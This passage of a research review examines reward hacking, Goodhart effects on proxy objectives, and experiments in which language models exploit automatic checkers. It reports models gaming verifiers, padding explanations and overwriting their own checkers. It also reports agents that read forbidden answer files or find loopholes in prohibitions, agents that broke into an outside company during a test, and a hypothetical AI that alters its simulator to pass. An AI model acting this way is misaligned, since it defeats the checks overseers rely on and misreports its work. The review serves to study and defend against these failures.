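Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic higher than cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because the kitchen is worth no more than either room it counts. A similar condition determines whether a proxy can safely count rooms of different value equally. It can if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points. If the kitchen is worth 3, it can't, because the proxy would score cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.5 together, higher than cleaning only the kitchen.

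These safe proxies stop being safe if the robot can act at random. For example, under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a robot that cleans only the attic, every day, has a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 1. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten has a proxy value of 0.9 and a true value of 1.9. The first robot therefore scores higher on the proxy even though its true value is lower.

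Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system can choose among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. The simplest version of the proof mixes the best and the worst policy in different proportions. Any other policy $\pi$ is as good as some mixture under the true reward and some mixture under the proxy. If these mixtures differ, one halfway between them is better than $\pi$ by one measure and worse by the other, so the pair is hackable. If they are the same for every $\pi$, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

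With a finite list of policies that do not all behave alike, by contrast, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and does not give every policy the same score. This is another reason to restrict a system's options, though finding the right proxy for a given list requires knowing the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts a dishwashing objective as hackable because the objective would give a poor score to a robot that solved climate change instead of washing dishes, which no robot is likely to do by accident. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward for some reference policy, and it is hackable only if optimising it gives a worse result than that policy.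 A company deciding whether to replace its current method with an AI would probably care more about the looser test. The strict theorem shows that a guarantee is unavailable in general, but not how often a proxy will fail.

### Why true reward rises and then falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy reward eventually lowers the true reward in small simulated environments, including grids, cliffs and random networks of states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one of each pair as the true reward, and made a series of proxies at increasing distances from it. In 19.3% of the 30,400 cases, the true reward fell from an earlier peak as they optimised the proxy harder. This suggests the problem is common but not the usual outcome, though environments with random rewards and at most a few hundred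 states may be a poor guide to real tasks.

The pattern also has a geometric explanation. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates give how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through the solid. The angle between the directions of two reward functions measures how different the functions are.

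Someone who wants to go north but follows a compass that points north-east will move north at first, because the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Suppose they then reach a wall that runs from west-north-west to east-south-east. Following it east-south-east still takes them further north-east, so they continue, but each step now takes them south. Every wall the optimiser meets creates this risk. The risk grows because progress along the proxy slows after each wall, which means the path points further from the proxy's direction.

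This leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the developers know that the true reward is at most an angle $\theta$ away from the proxy. They should stop when

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \lVert R\rVert \sin\theta$$

where $\lVert R\rVert$ is the fastest possible rate of gain, available before any wall gets in the way. When progress is slower than this, the path has turned so far from the proxy that at least one reward function within the angle $\theta$ would be falling. For the walker, $\theta$ is 45 degrees, so the threshold is about 71% of the fastest rate. Moving along the wall gives only about 38%, so the rule stops them at the wall.

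In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline in true reward. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops optimisation as soon as any plausible true reward would fall. The rule also needs a correct upper limit on the angle. If the angle is larger than the developers think, the result can be as bad as optimising without the rule.

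### Written and learned proxies

These theorems apply equally whether a programmer wrote the proxy or a neural network learned it from human comparisons. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) suggests that the strong form of the effect may apply to essentially any algorithm that changes a complex environment, even one that uses no machine learning.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the same point about any fixed objective based on outcomes. In one example, an AI maintains the software of an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. People could patch this objective once they understood the failure, but there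 are too many possible failures to list in advance.

They prove a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain, if the agent pursuing it is capable enough:

$$\text{bits required} \ge \frac{1}{p} \times D$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between a safe result and the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal, and grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. $p$ is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The formula divides by $p$ because whoever writes the objective doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, and so has to supply alternatives.

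This resembles Shah's argument that useful systems need many bits of information about what people want, but it is much more exact. The number of bits required is less clear. If an arbitrary goal would score about 0.01, safety means scoring 0.5, and $p$ is one in a million, the limit is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short novel. If $p$ is one in a trillion, it is 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a real case could involve millions or billions of terabytes, but they have not measured either factor. Their main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, whereas a single sentence forbidding the flooding of homes rules out a vast number of outcomes. They extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the number of alternatives could stay just as large.

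Where a proxy comes from still affects which errors it has. Written objectives are more likely to omit a concern entirely, which is the case Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse. A learned proxy can include a concern that nobody thought to mention, if that concern influenced people's choices. But it also picks up people's mistakes, so it tends to overrate whatever fools them. Researchers have measured how chatbots get worse when developers train them too hard against a reward model.

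Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two publicly available reward models and found them broadly consistent with light tails. A written objective based on a quantity such as profit could easily have heavier tails, since financial returns are heavy-tailed.

It is easier to judge when to stop optimising a learned proxy than a hand-written formula. Karwowski and colleagues note that developers might estimate the angle $\theta$ from the learning method and the amount of training data, or from expert judgements of the true reward. A hand-written formula has no training data from which to estimate it. Experts could still judge a sample of results, and if their judgements were used only to choose a stopping point, the system would learn very little about those judgements.

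### Stopping short of the best score

Many of these results depend on pushing the proxy to extremes, which suggests optimising it less strongly. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any limit on how much information people supply, some proxy combined with some level of restraint does better than not using the agent's abilities at all, but they do not show how to find either. The methods that follow try to restrain optimisation without needing human ratings.

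The simplest safeguard is a requirement that a system can fully meet. In the example with 1,000 designs, engineers could choose at random among the designs that score at least 2. With normal errors, the chosen design has an expected true value of about 1.3, compared with 2.3 for the top scorer. With Cauchy errors, it has an expected true value of about 0.5, compared with 0.006 for the top scorer. This method yields less value than picking the top scorer if the proxy is good, but much more if the proxy is bad.

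A pass mark of 2 works here because that is an ordinary score. Raising it to 100 would cut the expected true value in the Cauchy case to about 0.01, so someone has to know what an ordinary good design scores. The random choice matters just as much, because a system that searches through strange designs and submits the first one to pass may return something very untypical. Capping the score instead, so that anything above the cap counts the same, creates a further problem if extremes matter. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading system with capped rewards and penalties has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss. A requirement, like any written goal, also protects only what it mentions.

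Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, avoids having to pick a score. It begins with a distribution $P$ of ordinary actions and a fraction $q$. The system ranks the actions by proxy score and chooses at random from the best $q$ of them, so with $q = 0.01$ it picks from the top 1%. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the exact formula, in which no action's probability can exceed $P/q$. A limit on expected harm follows directly:

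$$E_{\text{quantiliser}}[\text{harm}] \le \frac{1}{q}\,E_P[\text{harm}]$$

If ordinary actions cause a disaster once in a million times, choosing at random from the 1% that the proxy ranks highest causes one at most once in 10,000 times. This limit holds however wrong the proxy is, and for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. No other method described here protects against concerns the objective leaves out unless someone first identifies them or measures the system's effects.

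The limit applies to harm and promises nothing about benefit, as the example shows:

| How the engineers choose | True value, normal error | True value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.006 |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 1.9 | 0.03 |
| Random choice among scores of 2 or more | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Quantilisation is also poorly suited to unprecedented achievements. If only one ordinary plan in a billion would produce a new drug, the system needs a $q$ of about one in a billion to find such a plan reliably, and the formula then allows a billion times the ordinary harm. Repeated use also weakens the limit on harm. A system that quantilises each of ten successive decisions with $q = 0.1$ could in theory multiply the harm by ten billion, whereas quantilising the whole plan at once with the same $q$ would multiply it by at most ten.

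Someone still has to supply the distribution $P$ and the threshold $q$. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) lists how an agent could set its own threshold as an open problem. Choosing $P$ is harder than choosing $q$ if the system is meant to avoid human models. For a general assistant, the obvious choice for $P$ is the actions a person would take, but a system that can produce those actions has a human model. A system that designs molecules could instead draw from known compounds or random variations on them, which contain little information about people. But random variations are safe only if most of them are harmless to make.

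In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's researchers argue that weaker optimisation would restrict all of an agent's planning and execution and significantly reduce its performance. They do not expect the added safety to justify that loss. Their argument seems right for companies competing to sell the most capable assistant, but it is less convincing for a single-purpose tool whose users would be satisfied with a good design.

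### Penalising side effects

A system could also optimise freely but be penalised for disturbing anything its objective leaves out. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, any gain in the proxy is a gain in true value if the robot keeps every omitted attribute exactly as it was. They concede that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. The penalty therefore has to use some general measure of impact. One proposal they cite, which resembles the penalty in Dalrymple's plan, compares the world with how it would probably be without the AI.

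Attainable utility preservation uses a different measure, based on what the system could still achieve. Designers give the system a set of auxiliary goals, which may be arbitrary, and it estimates how well it could pursue each of them after a given action. A simplified version of its reward for action $a$ is

$$R(a) - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,Q_i(a) - Q_i(\text{do nothing})\,\big|$$

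where $Q_i$ is its ability to achieve auxiliary goal $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a robot has to cross a room and the quickest route would break a vase. Breaking it would make any goal that involves the vase unattainable, so the robot goes around, even though no one told it that vases matter. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. This discourages the robot from acquiring money or control that would help with many goals, which is a common worry about powerful AI.

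The penalty treats good and bad effects alike. A cure for a disease changes what is possible in the world far more than a broken vase does. If $\lambda$ is high, the system may do nothing, as Shah feared, and if it is low, the system may cause serious damage to get a better score. The designers have to choose $\lambda$, the auxiliary goals and what counts as doing nothing, and the last of these is not obvious for a system that is already driving a car.

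The penalty is also a proxy, so a strong optimiser will look for harmful actions that barely increase it. The penalty measures the system's abilities, not people's. For example, fumes that make people ill might leave a robot just as able to reach every goal on its list. Someone would have to notice this and add clean air to the auxiliary goals, which is the same kind of work as adding it to the objective.

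## What happens when AI is trained against automatic checkers

Theorems and small simulations show that an optimiser can exploit a flawed objective, but not how often this happens in practice. Language models provide better evidence, because developers now train them on a very large scale against automatic checkers, mainly in mathematics and programming. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), is the largest current test of formal objectives. A program checks each answer and returns the reward.

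In the usual version, the model writes several answers to the same problem. The checker compares each one with an answer key, or runs it against a set of tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training algorithm then measures each reward $r_i$ against the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two answers out of eight pass, each passing answer gets a value of about +1.73 and each failing answer gets about −0.58. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and answers with negative values less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

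The formula treats a wrong answer that passes the same as a right one. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies of checker errors, found that programs that compare answers with a key err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In one audit, four set-ups of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that differed from the key only in how they were written. Software test suites more often accept wrong answers (false positives). For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, an automated attacker found a repair that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

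### Errors that average out

Suppose a checker makes mistakes at random. It passes a wrong answer with probability $a$ and fails a right one with probability $b$, whatever the answer contains. A right answer then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$, so the advantage of being right is

$$J = 1 - a - b$$

$J$ is the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the checker misjudges 20% of each, $J$ is 0.6. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts on theoretical grounds that the model will still learn to answer correctly as long as $J$ is above zero, though more slowly. It also predicts that the model will learn nothing if $J$ is zero, and that wrong answers will replace correct ones if $J$ is below zero.

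Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how checker errors affect training on short programming problems. For each group of answers, they reversed all the test results with a set probability. A model with 8 billion parameters scored within one percentage point of normal training at probabilities up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. It did much worse at 40%. The confidence intervals allow for larger losses, about three points at 20%.

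Reversing a whole group's results reverses the sign of every value in the formula, so if it happens 20% of the time, the correct signal keeps 60% of its strength. Errors in single answers did more damage. When the researchers independently reversed the results for 10% of answers, the model's best score was 0.864, against 0.900 with an accurate checker. This may be partly because a false positive that is the only pass in a group of eight gets a value of about +2.65, which strongly reinforces a wrong answer.

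These results should reassure anyone whose checker makes only random mistakes. But real checkers usually make the same mistake every time they see the same kind of answer, and Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled experiments do not model this. The wider evidence also comes mostly from one family of models. According to Gupta and Joshi, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and one Qwen model improved by 21 points on a mathematics test even when its rewards were random. Training a model like this can therefore make a bad checker look harmless. Researchers still disagree about why the model improved, and one suggestion is that it had already seen the test questions.

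### Errors a model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) added predictable errors to an otherwise perfect checker. The task was arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so the right answer was always known. When the checker wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format and ended up about as good as it would have without the errors.

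False positives were worse. In one version, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word and then do the sum, mostly correctly. Once nearly every answer passed, the model had nothing left to learn from, and its true accuracy stopped at 64%, compared with 86% under a perfect checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell below 1%. The model had learned to write what looked like a computer program and then make up its output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

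"Certainly" and "python" earned the same reward, but "Certainly" was compatible with doing the arithmetic, while "python" triggered a habit that replaced it. A checker's overall error rate therefore did not predict the damage in these experiments. The model could collapse completely even when the checker made very few errors at the start, because the model learned to cause those errors and so made them more common.

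Egashira and colleagues put these flaws in deliberately. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a flaw that a designer could easily overlook. Its puzzles describe some trains and their cars and list which trains go east and which go west. The model has to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tests whether the rule gives the right direction for each train in the puzzle.

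A model can pass the checker by listing the answers: train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west, and so on. The list is correct for every train in the puzzle, but it contains no rule. To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and checked the model's answer again. Renaming breaks a list of names but not a rule about, for example, red cars.

In a test of a range of models on 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, used the shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, while the full GPT-5 used it on only four of the 1,000. GPT-5-mini never used it when set to think briefly, but used it 32 times at medium effort and more than 80 times at high effort. Models trained without verifiable rewards never used it.

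The comparison between models suggests that RLVR was the cause, but doesn't prove it. The researchers had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two open models known to have been trained with RLVR, OLMo-3 7B and 32B, did not use the shortcut. But a version of the 32B model with more RLVR training used it 13 times.

Their training experiment is stronger evidence. It compared two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, trained identically on these puzzles except for the checker. With the ordinary checker, the model's reward kept rising after about step 250, but its score under the renaming test levelled off. By step 500 the gap between the reward and the score was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming test as the checker, the gap stayed near zero.

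The better checker needed no information about people. Someone only had to notice that a real rule should still hold when the names change, and write that down. A model could still pass this checker by listing the trains and describing each one's cars instead of naming it. Neither checker tests for the intended goal, which was a short rule that captures the pattern.

### A leaky test suite that did little harm

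Flaws that ordinary programmers leave in their tests may be less dangerous than a trick that works on every puzzle. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied such flaws in an experiment with preregistered main hypotheses and analysis.

The standard test suite for the programming problems Zhang used has about three tests per problem, and another project has written about 105 more for each. Zhang trained one set of models on the original tests and another on the extra ones. Everything else was the same, including the 250 problems and the 400 training steps. He then used the extra tests to score both sets of models on new problems.

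Training against the weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points. On new problems, however, the two sets of models differed by only 0.2 points. Zhang had decided beforehand to treat any difference up to 1.5 points as unimportant. Two other model families gave similar results.

The original tests did miss real errors. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs from the first model family that had passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, and found that about 48% were wrong. The rest failed because of problems with the extra tests or with how he applied them. But the share of wrong programs that earned a reward stayed flat during training, and the models had been producing the same wrong answers before training began. They seem to have kept making old mistakes without learning to exploit the tests.

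This is consistent with the puzzle experiments if models are more likely to learn a trick that works on many problems. A list of train names passes every puzzle, so each success makes the model more likely to give the same kind of answer on the next one. A program that mishandles an empty list passes only where nobody tested for an empty list, so rewarding it does little to help the model pass elsewhere. This is one possible explanation, but Zhang's models were also small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and he makes no claim about larger models or longer training. Helff and colleagues used a model several times larger, and their shortcut appeared only after a few hundred training steps.

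### Checking the reasons as well as the answer

In most studies of reward hacking, researchers cannot calculate the true reward for each answer, so they estimate it with better tests or human reviewers. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can calculate this reward exactly, including whether the model gave the right reasons.

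In this task, security rules decide whether to allow or block a request. Each request has ten features, such as which tool it uses and how the user logged in, with 124,416 possible combinations. The model states the decision and cites the features that caused it. A program can test every combination, so it can work out which features were enough to settle the decision and which made no difference. This provides process feedback without a human judge, but it scores the reasons the model cites, which may not be the ones it used.

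The true reward combines precision, the share of cited features that mattered, with recall, the share of the necessary features that the model cited:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If three features determine the decision and the model cites exactly those three, it scores 1. If it cites those three and five others, its precision is 3/8 and its score is about 0.55.

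The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on this exact reward and then on several worse ones, scoring every answer with the exact program throughout. The starting score was 0.73.

| What the checker rewarded | Score from the checker | True score | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact reward | Same as the true score | 0.87 | To cite the right features |
| Citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.94 | 0.67 | To cite extra features |
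| Citing all the necessary features | 0.97 | 0.69 | To cite extra features |
| The right decision, whatever the reasons | 1.00 | 0.71 | Almost nothing |

In the second and third cases, the checker did not penalize irrelevant features, so the model padded its explanations. One late answer cited eight features when three determined the outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory predicts this pattern for an objective that leaves something out.

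The last case failed for a different reason. The model already made the right decision nearly every time, so the answers in a group usually earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 training steps provided no learning signal. Developers usually set up RLVR to reward only the result, which does not encourage a model to explain itself well.

Some faulty checkers did little or no harm. One failed to distinguish certain related features but still tended to rank better explanations higher, and the model improved almost as much as it did with the exact reward. Using a language model as the judge also did no measurable harm here. Random errors made the training less effective but did not teach the model to pad its explanations.

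The padding result held up when the researchers repeated the experiment with other software and another model. The checker that rewarded "enough" features caused some damage in all ten repeat runs, and the damage was clearly larger than chance in seven of them. The researchers could not explain why the amount of damage varied.

### Checkers in mathematical research

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes using Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and an automatic checker to search for new mathematics. A language model writes programs that look for mathematical objects. The checker, another program, scores the best object each program finds, and the language model then writes variations on the programs that scored well. Across 67 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several.

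The researchers say the choice of checker is critical to the quality of what the system finds. They illustrate this with the problem of connecting 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. A natural score counts the lines and subtracts a penalty if the drawing contains a forbidden loop. The best solution, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has 175 lines.

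A penalty of 1,000 would be too small. Connecting every point to every other takes 1,225 lines, so that drawing would score 225 after the penalty and beat the right answer, even though it is full of triangles. As with the bus networks, a strict requirement would avoid the problem, but it would make the search harder because a drawing that is nearly right would score no better than one that is far from right.

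Mathematicians have a good second check in such cases because they can examine the finished object, and sometimes they can also ask for a proof. For one problem, AlphaEvolve found a construction that seemed to work in general. A second AI system then proved that it did, and a third translated the proof into Lean. The proof ruled out the possibility that the construction worked only for the sizes the checker had tried. People designing a bridge or a drug can run more simulations, but they can't prove that it will work in the world.

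### When an agent can reach the checker

The models discussed so far could only submit answers. AI agents that can open files and run commands may also be able to find the answer key or change the program that scores them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a small model could overwrite its own checker during training. By the end, it did so 99.9% of the time and solved only 1.2% of the problems. The model had backed off after its early attempts failed, then later succeeded, so a lull in tampering during training does not prove that the checker is safe.

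*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) measures how often trained agents take opportunities to cheat by planting them in text versions of games like Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi. An agent could play normally or look through files, some of which contained the solution or revealed a bug in the game. A program recorded whenever the agent read or exploited these files. Across 21 games, the 12 models did so in 8.5% to 28.5% of attempts, with an average of 17%, and more often in harder games. Telling them not to hack reduced the rate, but not to zero. An agent that had hacked once nearly always did it again in later games.

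A later paper, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026), tested newer models on 89 ordinary computing tasks, with the solution and tests for each task placed in a folder named "admin". GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of attempts with no special instructions, 15.9% with a vague warning to avoid unintended solutions, and 0% when told not to read the folder. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 47.7% of attempts with no warning, 59.8% with the vague warning, and 16.3% when told not to read the folder.

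The first figure probably overstates the misconduct, because a note in the folder described the files' purpose but did not forbid reading them, and many human programmers would have looked. In one case Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained the whole solution, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without it. The attempts after a clear prohibition are more worrying. Another model, GLM-5.2, reasoned that an instruction not to read the files did not forbid running them.

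The rates also depend heavily on the opportunity to cheat, so no single number measures a model's tendency to hack. Four of the same models cheated 78% to 100% of the time on another set of tasks, which they could pass only by satisfying tests that contradicted the instructions, and at most 2% of the time on a third set.

The problem has also occurred without planted files. During a test, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

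### From reward hacking to other misconduct

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in November 2025 that learning to reward hack, such as by cheating on programming tests, can lead a model to misbehave much more widely. Zhang cites this as a reason to take even quiet reward hacking seriously. He adds that the effect seems to depend on the behaviour being recognisable as cheating, whereas the wrong programs in his own experiment looked like honest attempts.

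One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers add a training instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, for example by telling the model that it may pass the tests by any means. The behaviour then counts as following instructions, so the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit and should show it less often once the instruction is removed. Anthropic describes related work in which this reduced reward hacking during reinforcement learning. In its own study, Anthropic found that it can be difficult to choose an instruction that works and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

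If the spread from cheating to other misconduct does depend on what cheating means, a system that has never learned about people might be less prone to it. Such a system could still exploit a faulty test, but it would have no concept of itself as a cheat and no knowledge of human misconduct to draw on. This would be an advantage of avoiding human models, though nobody appears to have tested it. However, the same system could not benefit from inoculation prompting, which works only if the system understands what it has been told.

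### Testing the checker before training

Developers can find flaws in a checker before a model exploits them. One way is fuzzing, a standard software testing method in which a program generates many awkward inputs to see what breaks. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to checkers. Ray's program takes a problem with a known answer and produces many wrong responses, such as one that mentions the right number but then concludes with a different one. It gives each response to the checker under test and to a stricter checker. If only the checker under test accepts a response, that checker likely has a flaw.

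Ray built checkers that contained common mistakes. The mathematics checker accepted any response whose first number was right, and it passed 100 of 120 wrong responses (83%). The program checker accepted programs that merely printed the expected output, and it passed 56% of wrong responses. He then repaired the checkers in steps. Requiring mathematics responses to mark their final answer reduced the number of wrong ones that passed from 100 to 28, and comparing numbers more strictly eliminated the rest.

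He also showed that such flaws are easy to find. Using only the rewards, a simple search found a wrong response that passed within its first two tries in 94 out of 100 cases. When the search then favoured whatever earned a reward, its average reward on the mathematics problems reached 0.97, though only 15% of its responses were correct.

The flaws in these checkers were planted, so the high rates don't show how common such flaws are. A test of Math-Verify, a widely used checker, gave a better idea. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses, all of which mentioned the right number in passing without presenting it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of them, but it could read only 76% of the responses, compared with 90% for Math-Verify. A checker that is too strict may reject good answers in unfamiliar forms.

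Two of the training studies suggest that checks like this can predict where training will reward wrong programs. Zhang took 16 sample programs per problem from an untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. These counts had a correlation of 0.80 with the rewards that wrong programs later earned on each problem. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of those rewards.

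Arunkumar and colleagues gave each checker pairs of explanations and measured how often it preferred the worse one. The checker that looked only at the decision was wrong 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the one that rewarded "enough" features was wrong 21% of the time. They also measured whether each checker tended to score explanations too high or too low. Scoring too high was more dangerous, because a model can learn to produce more of whatever the checker overrates. A checker with 30% random errors preferred the worse explanation in 31% of pairs, more often than the "enough" features checker, but the model could not exploit random errors.

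All these methods need something better than the checker to compare it with. Ray wrote stricter checkers, Zhang had a hundred extra tests per problem, and Arunkumar and colleagues could calculate the exact answer. Developers who had a perfect checker would train on it unless it was too slow or expensive, so in practice they compare a flawed checker with a less flawed one. Fuzzing also finds only the kinds of wrong answer that someone has thought to generate, whereas a training run is in effect a much longer and less predictable search for wrong answers that the checker accepts.

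For some tasks, the natural way to improve a checker is to add a model of human judgment. A program can tell whether an essay has 300 words and mentions a dog twice, but not whether it is sensible. According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), earlier attempts to stop models from exploiting such rules added a reward model trained on human preferences, or a language model that judged whether the answer did what the user intended.

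*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) combines exact rules with a language model to check a set of tasks for phone assistants. The rules check details such as which contact the assistant changed, and the language model checks details such as the wording of a message. The combined checker agreed with human verdicts 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model alone. The exact rules evidently improve accuracy a lot, but judging the wording of a message to a friend still requires some knowledge of people.

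### What this means for systems without human models

The language models in these experiments had all learned from human text, so none of them is an example of AI without human models. What they had to know for each exploit is still informative:

| Exploit | What the system had to discover | Knowledge of people needed |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the trains | The checker tests only the trains in the puzzle | None |
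| Padding an explanation | Irrelevant features cost nothing | None |
| Passing weak programming tests | Nothing, since an ordinary mistake was enough | None |
| Writing "python" | Answers containing a certain word pass | None, though the habit behind it came from human text |
| Overwriting the checker | Which file controls the score | Little |
| Opening the "admin" folder | The folder contains the answers | Some, to recognise what the files are |
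| Running files it was told not to read | The wording of the rule leaves a gap | A good deal, including language |

A system trained only on science and engineering could still find most of these exploits by trial and error, just as a plain evolutionary search found that tiny bus routes were the cheapest way to fill Holliday's quota. Removing human models would therefore not stop a system from exploiting its checker.

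Starting from human text could change which exploits the system finds, and how quickly. Reinforcement learning can reward a behaviour only after the system has tried it, and human text gives a language model many behaviours to try, including the "python" habit. A system that started without human text might never have found that flaw, or might have found an exploit that no language model would try.

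Exploits might also be easier to notice when the AI knows little about people. Helff and colleagues found that some models wrote their list of trains in the form of a rule, naming particular cars instead of trains. They take this as a sign of pressure to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the puzzle asked for a rule and the models produced something in that form. Even so, a system that knows what a reviewer expects can disguise an exploit more convincingly, which is the danger Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid.

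Programs that learn games by playing against themselves are the best example of formal objectives working well. Optimising AlphaZero hard to win at chess made it better at chess because the rules define the whole goal, so even a win by a bizarre sacrifice counts. As the player improves, its opponent improves too, so it keeps both winning and losing and always has something to learn from.

A complete goal is not enough to prevent cheating. The Tower of Hanoi also has complete rules, yet some of the agents that Roth and colleagues tested read the solution from a file or exploited a bug when they had the chance. AlphaZero could only make legal moves, and the program that determined which moves were legal was simple enough for its designers to get right.

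Few useful tasks meet both conditions. A system that can only submit proofs of correctly stated theorems comes close. A system that designs molecules could be confined in the same way, but a simulator would have to score the molecules, and the simulator's errors would be part of the objective.

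## The risks of learning goals from people

When an AI system learns from human approval, the people who check its finished work tend to overlook the same things as the people whose approval shaped it. This makes their review a weaker safeguard than, for example, a laboratory test of a molecule scored by a simulator, since the test is unlikely to repeat the simulator's errors. *Thoughts on Human Models* gives this as its main reason for avoiding human models.

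### The independent-audit argument

An independent audit is a check by people whose way of judging played no part in the system's training. In Kumar and Garrabrant's transit example, the team first tries its AI on data from invented cities, including some outlandish ones. The plans look reasonable and come with arguments and statistics in their favour. Whether the team should now trust the AI depends, they argue, on whether it models humans. Their reasoning has six steps:

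1. Nobody can measure directly whether a design is what people would want on reflection. Reviewers judge whether it looks good.
2. Some bad designs look good.
3. Passing review is evidence of quality only to the extent that good designs pass more often than bad ones.
4. A system that has learned what people approve of fits its designs partly to that approval, so more of its bad designs pass.
5. A system that knows about transport but not about people produces attractive bad designs only by accident.
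6. So a pass is better evidence when the system has no human model.

Bayes' rule shows how much difference this could make. Suppose 10% of a system's designs are good, and that good designs pass review 90% of the time and bad ones 5% of the time. Then

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 67\%$$

If training on human approval lifts the bad designs' pass rate to 50%, the result is

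$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.5} \approx 17\%$$

The reviewers still pass 90% of the good designs, but a pass now multiplies the odds that a design is good by only 1.8, down from 18.

The calculation is unfair to preference learning in one respect, because it keeps the share of good designs at 10%. Approval contains a lot of information about what is good, so a system that learns from it should produce good designs more often. That share would have to rise to about 53% for a design that passes review to again have a 67% chance of being good. This could well happen on ordinary tasks. But the team would then be relying mainly on the training, because the review would raise its confidence only from 53% to 67%.

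One could also reply that people prefer not to be fooled, so a system that had learned their preferences properly would not fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant answer that the system must then have learned this particular preference. If it has not, they expect it to fool people to the extent that a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one.

The fourth step is a claim about what training does, and they had no experiment to support it.

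### Approval without improvement

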